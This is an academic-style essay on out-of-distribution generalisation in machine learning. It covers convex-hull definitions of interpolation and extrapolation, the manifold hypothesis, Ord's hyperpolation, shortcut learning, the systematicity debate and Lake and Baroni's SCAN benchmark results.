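A case is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular distribution. A photograph of a penguin falls outside a collection of cats and dogs but inside a collection of birds. Being unlike every training example doesn't by itself make a case out-of-distribution. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) gives the example of the bell-shaped normal distribution in many dimensions. Its probability density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell some way out, so a point at the centre would probably be far from every training example.

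The boundary is also a matter of degree. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) compares it to the sorites paradox, the puzzle about how many grains make a heap, and provides 64 sets of 5,000 artificial images, graded by how far their content and appearance have shifted. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses short strings of letters to grade tests for language models in a similar way. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on, so that APPL becomes NCCY, and another moves the first letter to the end, which turns NCCY into CCYN. Test items can use exactly the operations from training, new combinations of them, a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar operations, or only unfamiliar ones, and a score at one of these grades is little help in predicting the score at the next.

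Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, think the ambiguity of the term is dangerous, because people may believe they have made general progress on out-of-distribution data when they have made it only in limited cases. They criticise the standard definition, which covers any difference between two distributions, and separate four meanings: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Going by the names, blurred copies of the training scans would be a transformed distribution, and scans from another hospital's scanner a related one. A complement distribution would contain whatever the original leaves out, and a synthetic one would be built by researchers for the purpose. A model that copes with blur may fail on a scan of an organ it has never seen, so researchers who report robustness to "out-of-distribution data" have to say which kind they tested.

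The GenBench project has a more detailed way to describe tests in language research. In their review for the project, Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments from 449 papers along five axes.

| Axis | What it records | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why anyone ran the test | Practical use; comparison with people; whether the model learned the intended task; fairness |
| Generalisation type | What the model must carry over | New combinations of parts; grammatical structure; tasks; languages; domains; robustness to quirks of the data |
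| Shift type | What changed statistically | Inputs; input-label relation; both; several shifts at once; a shift that nobody checked |
| Shift source | Where the difference came from | Naturally different texts; an artificial split of natural texts; one generated set; all generated |
| Shift locus | Where in the pipeline it falls | Between training and test; within fine-tuning (later training on a narrower task); between pretraining (the first, general stage) and later training; between pretraining and test; several of these |

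The unchecked shifts matter most for arguments about LLMs. When the training data is secret, outside researchers can design questions that look new, but they cannot confirm that the model never saw them. Hupkes and colleagues call this an "assumed shift". A good score may then reflect memorisation, and a bad one doesn't show how much the questions differed from the training data. Both sides of the dispute cite such results, which are weaker evidence than results from a model whose training data researchers could search.

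### Shortcuts

The typical failure on changed data is *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) splits the input into an invariant part, whose relation to the label stays the same when the surroundings change, and a spurious part, whose relation to the label changes with them. A model that relies on the spurious part loses no accuracy until the surroundings change.

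A well-known example comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Doing this properly requires reading the premise. But in 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it got about 67 per cent right on SNLI, a standard data set. Always giving the most common answer gets about 34 per cent. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording. For instance, they often used a negative word when they needed a contradiction.

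An ordinary held-out test cannot reveal this. The test sentences came from the same crowd workers and contain the same clues, so a model that exploits them scores well, and Hoeffding's bound correctly implies that it will get a similar score on more sentences from the same source. Hupkes and colleagues report that models for this task generalise poorly from one data set to another. The tendency that helps networks find general patterns probably makes the problem worse, since negative words that recur across thousands of examples are the sort of shared pattern that networks learn quickly.

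### People and models on altered pictures

Researchers have compared people and machines on shifted inputs most directly in vision. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, and a standard network trained on ImageNet chose it about 22 per cent of the time. Relying on texture had worked well on ordinary photographs, so this was a shortcut in the sense above.

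The gap has since narrowed a lot. A Google network trained on about four billion images reached 87 per cent on the same measure in 2023. In a larger study in 2021, Geirhos and colleagues collected 85,120 responses from 90 people to pictures with noise, low contrast, missing colour and other alterations, and tested 52 models on the same pictures. The best models were more accurate than the people on most of the picture sets, although the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. People and models still tended to fail on different pictures.

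So it is out of date to say that human vision copes with altered images while machine vision breaks down, though the differing errors do suggest that the two reach their answers in different ways. Most of the models that closed the gap had trained on far more pictures than ImageNet holds, and a collection gathered from the web includes plenty of blurry photographs, sketches and bad lighting. Some of the alterations may therefore hardly have counted as a shift for those models, or for the people, who had all seen fog and dusk before the experiment.

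Madan (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, calls out-of-distribution generalisation "the achilles heel of modern AI", but argues that varied training data does much to improve it, beyond what larger data sets or better architectures achieve. If so, a model's poor score on images from a changed source may be due more to its training data than to a limit of machines in general.

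Human generalisation isn't the upper limit in every domain. Hupkes and colleagues point out that models already generalise better than people at identifying the language of a text, and that people don't typically excel at carrying a skill from one language to another.

### Drawing the distribution wide enough

Someone might object that the distinction depends only on how we describe the source. The shop's spring has only held parcels of up to 4 kilograms, so a 5-kilogram parcel counts as out-of-distribution. But if we describe the source as "all parcels that people send", the same parcel is in-distribution, even though the parcels, the spring and the clerk haven't changed.

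Formally, training and test cases can always be treated as selections from one distribution. Hupkes and colleagues describe a test this way, starting from a "base distribution" that covers all the data and selecting training and test cases from it by some property, such as sentence length. Adding information to the input can even remove a change in the relation between inputs and labels. If every review carries a tag that says "software" or "mascara", then "it doesn't run" no longer has contradictory labels, and if both tags appear in training and test, there may be no shift left.

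But the guarantees do not carry over to the new description. Hoeffding's bound and similar bounds require cases drawn independently from the distribution in question. If half of all parcels weigh more than 4 kilograms, the probability that 1,000 random draws would all weigh 4 kilograms or less is 1 in 2<sup>1,000</sup>. A thousand measurements of light parcels are therefore not a random sample of all parcels, whatever we call them, and we cannot use the bound to predict how the clerk will do on heavy ones.

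Even a fair sample from a wide distribution can hide a failure. If heavy parcels make up 1 per cent of the total, a clerk who gets every one of them wrong adds only one percentage point to the average error. That average doesn't help a customer who ships heavy boxes of books. Anyone who widens the distribution therefore has to report the error for each part of it separately, which reintroduces the distinction between the same source and a changed one as a distinction between parts of a single distribution.

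Another way to avoid the distinction is to drop the assumption of independent draws. *Solomonoff induction* is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The LessWrong page *distributional shifts* notes that it does not assume independent draws, so strictly speaking distributional shift does not exist for it. The practical problem remains, however, and the page still raises the concern that some hypotheses behave well during training and differently afterwards. "All emeralds are grue" is a harmless example.

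The objection has some force when somebody widens the data as well as the description. A shop that starts weighing heavy parcels really has turned a hard case into an easy one, and companies that train models on increasingly varied text and pictures do the same on a huge scale. But "it was all in the training distribution somewhere" is then a factual claim, and anyone who uses it to explain away a machine's success should be able to say what the training data contained and how often.

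### What either test means for a person

These definitions were made for data sets and don't fit people well. In *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, Geisa and colleagues (2021) observe that twentieth-century learning theory mostly assumed training and evaluation on the same distribution. They drop that assumption, but still discuss how poorly their own framework captures biological learning.

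A person's experiences are far from independent draws. What they see in one minute depends heavily on what they saw the minute before, and partly on where they chose to look. The source also changes as they grow up, move house or take a new job. People keep learning during any test, and nobody can reset them and run it again.

A narrow job can come close to meeting the theory's assumptions. A hospital might give a radiologist 1,000 scans picked at random from last year's, and she might misread 80. If we ignore fatigue and anything she learns along the way, we can use the spam filter calculation to estimate her error rate on scans of this sort. We still wouldn't know whether the scans are in-distribution for her, because that depends on how much of her prior experience we count.

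Madan opens with the case of Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who landed on the Hudson River in January 2009 after a flock of geese knocked out both engines over New York. All 155 people on board survived. His only training for landing on water had been a classroom discussion. The river was far out of distribution compared with his previous landings, but much of the task was familiar from what he had learned about gliding, speed and height over decades of flying. Madan presents the story as an example of an ability that machines lack, but he also asks whether people really adapt so easily, and mentions that one of his supervisors doubts that they can truly generalise beyond experience.

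One landing isn't enough to settle that, because Hoeffding's margin for a single case at 95% confidence is more than 100 percentage points, which rules out no error rate. To measure people's error rate on unfamiliar problems, researchers have to give many people many problems. They usually have to invent the material to know what was unfamiliar about the problems. They can then control how much of it each participant sees before the test, but not the knowledge and skills the participant already has.

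## Deciding whether a case lies inside past experience

People who claim that machines only interpolate mean that each new case lies somewhere among the cases the machine learned from. We can make this exact by describing every case with a list of *d* numbers, so that each case becomes a point in a space of *d* dimensions. A parcel described only by its weight is a point on a line. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. We can then ask whether a new point lies inside the region that the known points enclose.

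### A string round the known points

A *convex combination* of the known points *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub> is a weighted average of them,

*x* = α<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub>,

in which no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The *convex hull* is the set of all such averages. For points on a flat sheet of paper, it is the area inside a string stretched round them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as predicting at a point inside the hull or on its boundary, and extrapolation as predicting anywhere else. If the shop has weighed parcels of 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilograms, a 2.5-kilogram parcel lies in the hull, because 2.5 = ½ × 2 + ½ × 3. A 5-kilogram parcel lies outside, because no average of these weights can exceed 4.

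With more than one dimension, a case can lie outside the hull even if each of its values is within the range already seen. Suppose the shop also records length, and its four parcels so far are 1 kg and 10 cm, 1 kg and 20 cm, 4 kg and 40 cm, and 4 kg and 50 cm. A new parcel of 3.5 kg and 15 cm is within the old range for both weight and length. But if we take the weight in kilograms and subtract a tenth of the length in centimetres, the old parcels score 0 or −1 and the new one scores 2. A point lies outside the hull exactly when some weighted sum of its coordinates, with negative weights allowed, is higher than the same sum for every known point. Each added dimension allows many more such sums, which gives a new case more ways to fall outside.

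### Why nearly every new picture is outside

Balestriero and colleagues begin with points drawn at random from a ball in *d* dimensions. In their theorem, as *d* grows, a new point almost certainly lies inside the hull of the known points if there are more than 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>/*d* of them, and outside it if there are fewer. That threshold is about 51 points for 20 dimensions and about 10<sup>13</sup> for 100.

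*On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (Sidorov, 2018) uses a known result that the convex hull of *k* points in a *d*-dimensional ball fills at most *k*/2<sup>*d*</sup> of the ball's volume. In 20 dimensions, the hull of 51 points fills at most 0.005 per cent of the ball, so a new point drawn uniformly from the ball will almost certainly fall outside the hull.

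A threshold of roughly 2<sup>*d*/2</sup> applies to whether any of the *known* points lies inside the hull of the others, not to whether a new point does. Each of *N* known points has a chance of at most about *N*/2<sup>*d*</sup> of lying inside, so the chance that at least one does is at most about *N*²/2<sup>*d*</sup>, which stays small until *N* gets near 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>. For a single new point, Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, cite a proof that when points are drawn from a ball, it takes about *d*<sup>*d*/2</sup> known points before the new one is likely to fall inside their hull. That is about 10<sup>13</sup> points for 20 dimensions and 10<sup>100</sup> for 100. A cube takes fewer, about 2.14<sup>*d*</sup>, which is roughly four million for 20 dimensions and 10<sup>33</sup> for 100. All of these results are limits for large *d*, so the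 figures are rough, but they strengthen the argument of Balestriero and colleagues.

Photographs don't fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested real photographs. They used a network trained to classify ImageNet, which turned each picture into 512 numbers called *features*. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these features at random and measured what share of 100,000 test pictures lay in the hull of a million training pictures. They did the same with an untrained network and with random mixtures of the pixels.

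| ImageNet test pictures inside the hull | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network's features | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| Untrained network's features | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| Random mixtures of pixels | 81% | 48% | 22% |

Using all 512 features could not raise these shares. Any weights that reproduce a picture on all 512 features also reproduce it on any 30 of them, so a picture outside the hull on 30 features is also outside it on the full set. Training does not bring new pictures into the hull either. At 30 dimensions, fewer of them fall inside it with the trained network's features than with random mixtures of pixels.

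On this definition, nearly all machine learning on pictures is extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that, since the networks do well anyway, being inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will generalise. But if every prediction is extrapolation, the label is no longer very informative. Cao (2025), in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate*, worries that the word "always" makes extrapolation sound banal.

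Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, measured how far the CIFAR-10 test pictures lie outside the hull of the training set. The distances ranged from 1 to 27 per cent of the hull's diameter, which is modest but not negligible. When they replaced each test picture with the nearest point of the hull, a network's accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to 33 per cent, so the part of a picture that lies outside the hull contains much of the information the network uses to recognise it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) describes interpolation and extrapolation as working "in tandem", with training setting the boundaries between classes inside the hull and the network using extensions of those boundaries to classify new pictures just outside it.

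### Measuring along the shore

Many researchers would reply that the string is drawn around the wrong thing. Nearly all possible grids of pixels look like static, and photographs are a tiny and special part of them. According to the *manifold hypothesis*, real data lie on or near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2024) gives the example of mobile phones in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*. Plotting a phone's position in space takes three numbers, but nearly all phones lie on the two-dimensional surface of the Earth. According to Freeborn (2026) in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the AI researcher François Chollet holds that the interpolation that matters takes place along the manifold, which a network learns to unfold.

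For example, suppose four weather stations stand on the shore of a round lake, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees as seen from the centre, and we want to predict the temperature at a house on the shore at 45 degrees. On a map with the lake's radius as the unit, the stations are at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the house is at about (0.71, 0.71). The hull of the stations is a diamond containing every point where the absolute values of *x* and *y* add up to at most 1. For the house they add up to about 1.41, so it is outside the hull. The midpoint between the two nearest stations is (0.5, 0.5), which is in the water.

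But measured by angle around the shore, the house is at 45°, exactly halfway between the stations at 0° and 90°. The same prediction is therefore extrapolation in *x* and *y* but interpolation in angle. Adding more stations would not change the result in *x* and *y*, because the straight edges of the hull always cut inside the curved shore. With 1,000 evenly spaced stations, a new house is at most about five millionths of the lake's radius outside the hull, but it still counts as extrapolation.

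If positions are measured as angles from 0 to 360 degrees, a house at 315 degrees is outside the known range of 0 to 270, although it too stands between two stations. Ord points out that the distinction may not apply at all on a closed surface such as a sphere, because an outline divides the surface into two finite parts and it isn't obvious which one is the inside.

In the lake example, the manifold reply works only if the learner knows about the shore and can measure along it, and if there are enough stations for the temperature to change smoothly from one to the next. The new house must also be on the shore, because the angle alone is no help for a house on a hill behind the lake. Anyone who says that a machine interpolates along the data manifold is therefore assuming that the new case lies on the manifold, which is often what is in dispute in an argument about novelty.

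Balestriero and colleagues had expected this reply, and tested points on a one-dimensional path that winds through a space of many dimensions. They found that keeping new points inside the hull still required the number of known points to grow exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the path. This result is correct but does little to weaken Chollet's view, because they still defined the hull by straight lines through the surrounding space, whereas Chollet measures along the path.

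### How many dimensions does a network use?

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried to measure position on the manifold directly. He trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and took the 128 numbers that each network computes just before its answer. He then trained a second network, an *autoencoder*, to compress those 128 numbers into 2, 4, 8 or 16 and then rebuild them. With 8 numbers, and sometimes only 4, the first network classified pictures as well from the rebuilt values as from the originals. In those small spaces, nearly all the test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures.

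This reverses the earlier result for much the same sort of network layer. But with 16 numbers, only about half the test pictures were inside the hull. The network performs equally well with 8 numbers or 16, so its performance does not settle which is its "real" space. One can prefer 8 as the simpler description, but squeezing points into fewer dimensions tends to put them inside the hull whether or not they were inside before. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to draw flat maps of the corners of an eight-dimensional cube. Each corner of the cube lies outside the hull of all the others, but on the maps, corners appeared in the middle of other corners.

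Both of Bonnasse-Gahot's tasks also have only ten classes. The networks choose between them by comparing ten scores, so it is not very surprising that a handful of numbers is enough. A language model chooses its next word or piece of a word from tens of thousands, and may well need a much larger space. Freeborn thinks that both accounts are probably right, and that most predictions by deep networks are extrapolation by the convex-hull test but close to interpolation on the manifold. I agree, provided that "the manifold" means one that somebody has specified.

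Bonnasse-Gahot's other finding seems more useful to me. He compared pictures inside and outside the hull in the 16-dimensional space. Being inside the hull did not reliably predict whether the network would get a picture right, and distance from the nearest training picture was a better predictor. The network was usually right about a picture just outside the hull if it was close to a training example, but not about one deep inside the hull if it was far from any example. Chollet calls this pattern *local generalisation*. The evidence comes from small networks, and one combination of network and data set only partly fit the pattern, though those networks performed poorly. Bonnasse-Gahot contrasts the pattern with human abilities, but he did not test any people.

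*Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* reports that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions tend to approach a constant, which is often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. A clerk this cautious, asked about a 100-kilogram parcel, would say 2.5 centimetres, the average of the four stretches already measured, instead of extending the line.

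### Other boundaries, and other things to put inside them

Choosing a space is even more awkward for text than for pictures. One standard way to turn a sentence into numbers is to record, for each position and each word in the dictionary, a 1 if the word is in that position and a 0 if it isn't. Every sentence of a given length is then a corner of a cube, and no corner of a cube is an average of other corners. If a model has read "the cat sat" and a million other three-word sentences, but not "the dog sat", then "the dog sat" is outside the hull. The same is true of any three-word sentence the model hasn't read, so "extrapolation" in this space means only that a sentence isn't an exact copy of one in the training data.

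*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines interpolation as staying within the *support* of the training distribution, roughly the set of cases that the source can produce, rather than within the hull. The shop's customers bring parcels in half-kilogram steps from 1 to 4 kilograms, so a 2.25-kilogram parcel is inside the hull but outside the support. If the shop had so far weighed only parcels of up to 3 kilograms, a 4-kilogram parcel would be inside the support but outside the hull.

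The same paper measures extrapolation as the worst error a model could make at a given distance from the support after learning everything inside the support perfectly. How much distance matters depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning which models it considers. If the spring follows a straight line and the learner considers only straight lines, a perfect fit on the support is perfect everywhere. If the learner considers every possible curve, the error outside the support has no limit.

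*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) treats whole training distributions, rather than single cases, as the points. Suppose a flu classifier has learned from two hospitals, where 10 and 20 per cent of patients have flu. Pooling their records in different proportions can give any rate between 10 and 20 per cent, and these mixtures form the hull of the two distributions. A third hospital with a rate of 30 per cent is outside the hull, although every patient there may look just like patients in the other two. Whether the classifier is extrapolating therefore depends on whether the question is about the patient or the hospital.

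### Leaving the known dimensions

Ord divides cases outside the convex hull into those inside the *affine hull* and those outside it. The affine hull is the set of all *affine combinations*, which are weighted sums whose weights still add up to 1 but may be negative. For the shop's parcels, 5 = 2 × 4 − 1 × 3, so 5 kilograms is in the affine hull of the known parcel weights but not in their convex hull. The affine hull of two points is the whole line through them, and the affine hull of three points that don't share a line is a whole plane.

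Now suppose the shop made all its measurements at 20 °C and records the temperature as a second coordinate. Any combination of the measurements with weights that add up to 1 also has a temperature of 20 °C, so a parcel at 40 °C is outside the affine hull. Ord calls a prediction interpolation if it is inside the convex hull, as for a 2.5-kilogram parcel at 20 °C. He calls it extrapolation if it is outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, as for a 5-kilogram parcel at 20 °C, and *hyperpolation* if it is outside both, as for any parcel at 40 °C.

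A well-known failure of neural networks may be of this last sort. Freeborn describes an experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a network, using only even numbers, to return whatever number it was given. It managed nearby even numbers but produced nonsense for odd ones. Although 3 lies between 2 and 4 on the number line, any odd number lies outside the training data along one dimension if the network receives numbers as binary digits. Every even number then ends in 0, so the final digit never varies during training.

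It seems impossible to say anything about a dimension in which nothing has ever varied. Ord argues that it can be done, and his main example is the curve

*f*(*x*) = cos(√(*x*² + 400)).

Suppose scientists have measured this curve finely enough to work out its formula, cos(√(*x*² + 400)), and want to know what surface it might be a slice of. The seemingly arbitrary 400 is 20², and √(*x*² + *y*²) is the distance *r* of the point (*x*, *y*) from the origin. So we get the curve by cutting the surface cos(*r*) along the line *y* = −20. That surface is a pattern of circular ripples, and its formula is shorter than the formula for the slice.

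Other surfaces contain the same curve. Here are three that match every measurement along *y* = −20, with what each implies at the point (0, 10):

| Surface | Value at (0, 10) |
|---|---|
| Ripples round (0, 0): cos(√(*x*² + *y*²)) | −0.84 |
| Ripples round (0, −40): cos(√(*x*² + (*y* + 40)²)) | 0.96 |
| The same curve at every *y*: cos(√(*x*² + 400)) | 0.41 |

Infinitely many others fit too, since adding *c*(*y* + 20) to any of these changes nothing along the measured line. Ord accepts that the problem has no unique solution, but replies that interpolation and extrapolation don't have one either, as the three curves for the spring showed. He prefers the surface with the simplest formula. His second example works the same way. The hyperbola √(*x*² + 1), which is the edge of the patch of light that a lamp throws on a wall, is a slice of a simple cone.

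### What hyperpolation borrows

The ripple example depends heavily on symmetry. Along the line *y* = −20, the data contain only one value of *y*, but they contain every distance *r* from the origin of 20 or more, as Ord notes. Suppose we want the value at (0, 30). That point is 30 from the origin, and so is the measured point at *x* = √500, or about 22.4. If we assume that only distance matters, we can copy the value from there. In *x* and *y* this is hyperpolation, but in *r* it is looking up a known answer. At (0, 10) the distance is 10, less than any in the data, so in *r* the prediction is extrapolation. As with the lake, what we call the task depends on the coordinates we use.

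That is fine for ripples, because *x* and *y* are both directions in space and we have good reason to expect them to behave alike. Weight and temperature are not interchangeable in this way. We can't tell from four stretches measured at 20 °C how heat affects a spring, so a clerk who predicts the effect correctly has learned about hot metal somewhere else.

Prior knowledge matters even more in Ord's example of a photograph. A viewer who imagines what happens next is predicting change over time, though all the pixels in the photograph come from a single moment. Ord says that people do this using detailed expectations, for instance that autumn leaves fall and don't rise back onto the tree. These expectations come partly from evolution and partly from experience. One could object that this is ordinary extrapolation from a lifetime of watching things move. Ord comes close to granting this for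 machines. Video generators hyperpolate from a still picture when they turn it into a film, but they learned to do so from many films, presumably by interpolating and extrapolating among them. Whether the task counts as hyperpolation depends on whether "the known points" are the pixels of one photograph or everything the viewer or machine saw beforehand.

Another objection is that there is no rule for choosing the new dimension. Most of Ord's examples supply it. In the shop, temperature stayed constant, but humidity, altitude, the age of the spring and the name of the clerk may have too, and the four measurements don't show which of these matters. The definition doesn't cover how to think of the right one, which may be the hardest part of the job.

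In mathematics, a function's values on a line sometimes determine its values off the line. A function is *analytic* if, near every point, it equals a power series, an infinite sum of powers of *x*. An analytic function on the ordinary number line has at most one analytic extension to the complex plane, where numbers have a second, "imaginary" coordinate. But this uniqueness depends on the strong assumption that the extension is analytic. Extending Ord's curve this way gives a function with complex values, not the ripples.

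The definition also counts too many cases as hyperpolation. A picture at ImageNet's usual size consists of 150,528 numbers, but the affine hull of 50,000 such pictures has at most 49,999 dimensions. So for a network trained on those pictures, almost any new one, even a slightly grainy copy of an old one, lies outside the hull and requires hyperpolation. In the coding of sentences as ones and zeros, a single made-up word has the same effect. Ord suggests that a lack of hyperpolation explains the limited creativity of AI systems in 2024, and psychologists have tested whether people can predict in an unseen dimension. In both cases, the new dimension has to be one that somebody would care about, and geometry alone doesn't identify those.

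### What "it only interpolates" can mean

The claim that image classifiers only interpolate is false if the space consists of pixels. If the space consists of sentences encoded as ones and zeros, the claim means that the model only copies, and one new sentence refutes it. The claim may be true in the space of coordinates that a network has learned, but somebody has to specify which coordinates and how many, preferably before seeing where the test cases fall. Otherwise a critic can always find a space in which a machine's success lies between known examples, and a defender can find another in which it doesn't.

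The claim also doesn't show that the machine blends old answers, because a question's position relative to the hull doesn't determine how the learner answers it. For example, the wavy curve for the spring predicts a longer stretch at 2.5 kilograms than at either 2 or 3. Language models sometimes behave similarly. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports the probability that a model gave to an answer as its input moved in small steps along a straight line between the numerical codes of two objects. In about 20 per cent of cases, the probabilities along the way differed from those at the two ends by more than simple blending could explain.

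A more promising version of the claim is that a machine's accuracy falls with distance from its training examples, while a person's falls more slowly or not at all. Researchers could test this if they fixed in advance a measure of distance that applied to both. Choosing one is difficult because people and machines take in different things. It would be unfair to judge the machine by its pixels and the person by concepts such as "dog" or "spring". The human eye has more than 100 million light-sensitive cells, so if the convex-hull test is applied to raw input, a person who recognises a friend across the street is almost certainly extrapolating too.

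## Testing whether known parts can be recombined

Geometry represents each case as a single point, but a sentence has parts, so researchers can also describe what is new about it in terms of those parts. Someone who has read "the cat sat" and "the dog barked" already knows every word of "the dog sat" and the pattern that joins them, so only the combination is new. *Compositional generalisation* is the ability to understand or produce new combinations of known parts using known rules. Hupkes and colleagues remark that it is easier to define mathematically than to test in an experiment, since the tester has to know which parts and rules the learner already has.

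### Systematicity and productivity

*Productivity* is the capacity to build and understand an unlimited number of sentences from a finite stock of words and rules. For example, "this is the dog that chased the cat" can grow into "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", and no rule of English limits how many such clauses can be added. Nobody actually understands infinitely many sentences, but the claim is that this is because of limited memory, patience and time rather than grammar.

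*Systematicity*, a more modest property, means that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, contrast this with learning a language from a huge phrase book. A tourist could memorise the foreign phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, a gap that native speakers don't have.

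### The 1988 argument

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher, and Zenon Pylyshyn, a psychologist, published their paper in 1988 as an attack on connectionism, the view that the mind works like a network of simple connected units. Today's language models descend from the networks they had in mind. Their argument from systematicity goes roughly like this:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
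2. A classical symbol system, such as an ordinary computer program, stores a thought as an arrangement of parts, for example *loves*(*John*, *girl*). A system that can put these parts together can also put them together as *loves*(*girl*, *John*), so we should expect it to be systematic.
3. A network need not store thoughts as arrangements of parts. It could have one unit for "John loves the girl" and none for the reverse. If it does turn out to be systematic, the fact that it is a network doesn't explain why.
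4. So the mind, at the level of thoughts, is a classical symbol system. A network may at best describe how the brain implements that system, as electronic circuits run a program.

They thought the first premise held for animals too, and were "prepared to bet" that any animal that could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger.

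The conclusion allows for networks that behave systematically. *From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes the argument as a dilemma. Either networks fail to reproduce the systematicity of human behaviour, or they succeed by merely implementing a symbol system, in which case they offer no new theory of the mind. Experiments can determine whether networks fail, but it is much less clear what experiment could show that a successful network merely implements a symbol system.

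### Can a network store parts?

Paul Smolensky disputed the third premise. His paper *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* describes how a network can store an arrangement of parts without reserving a unit for each part. His *tensor product* method gives a list of numbers to every role in a sentence and to everything that can fill a role.

Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). To make John the lover, we multiply each of his numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives a grid with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). Making Mary the loved one gives the rows (3, −3) and (1, −1). Adding the two grids gives the code for "John loves Mary":

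| | |
|---|---|
| 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 |

Each number in this grid depends on both John and Mary, but we can still work out who the lover is. We multiply each row by (1, 1), add the products and halve the sum, which gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and (1, 2) is John. The same steps with (1, −1) give Mary. The procedure also works for "Mary loves John", whose grid has rows (4, 2) and (3, −1). A network that can use this code for one of the sentences can therefore use it for the other.

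Phillips and Halford report that networks of this type matched people's ability to generalise from structure alone, while two more widely used types did not. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini argues that Smolensky's networks can explain systematicity without implementing a classical system, against the obvious objection that they are just a symbol system built out of units. In either case, the designer has put the roles and fillers in by hand, so the method doesn't show that an ordinary network would discover them.

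Russin and colleagues recount two objections to the logic of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a symbol system, but their case against networks rests on features that such a network would also have. Their argument would therefore prove that this network isn't systematic either. Robert Hadley objected to the demand that systematicity follow *necessarily* from a system's design, because a programmer can write a symbol system with gaps in it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, accept that such programs are possible, but reply that a symbol system is systematic unless someone adds extra rules to create the gaps, whereas a network isn't systematic by default.

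Other critics doubt that people are as systematic as the first premise requires. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland gave the example "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", a grammatical sentence that hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn blame limited memory rather than limited knowledge of English, since people do better with more time or with pencil and paper. They also treat idioms such as "kicked the bucket" as exceptions. Their defence is plausible, but it makes the premise hard to refute, because any human mistake can count as a lapse. Anyone who excuses people's mistakes this way has to consider excusing networks' mistakes too.

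### A language of 20,910 commands

For a long time the debate relied mostly on thought experiments. Russin and colleagues describe a test that the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in the 1980s. A language with ten names and ten predicates has 100 possible sentences. One speaker might understand them by combining names with predicates, while another might have memorised 100 separate meanings. The two would behave identically on those 100 sentences. But if we teach each of them one sentence containing a new name, only the first should understand that name with the other nine predicates.

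Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned this idea into a benchmark called SCAN. The learner translates commands into sequences of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, where LTURN is a left turn, and "walk after run" becomes RUN WALK. The grammar has 13 words and allows 20,910 commands, each with one correct translation.

What such a test measures depends on how the tester splits the commands between training and test. Lake and Baroni trained many recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sentence one word at a time, and the best of them scored as follows:

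| Split | Seen in training | Test commands | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Held-out "turn left" | "Turn left" only by itself; other actions in all combinations | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| Held-out "jump" | "Jump" only by itself; other actions in all combinations | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |
| Length | Commands needing up to 22 actions | Commands needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |

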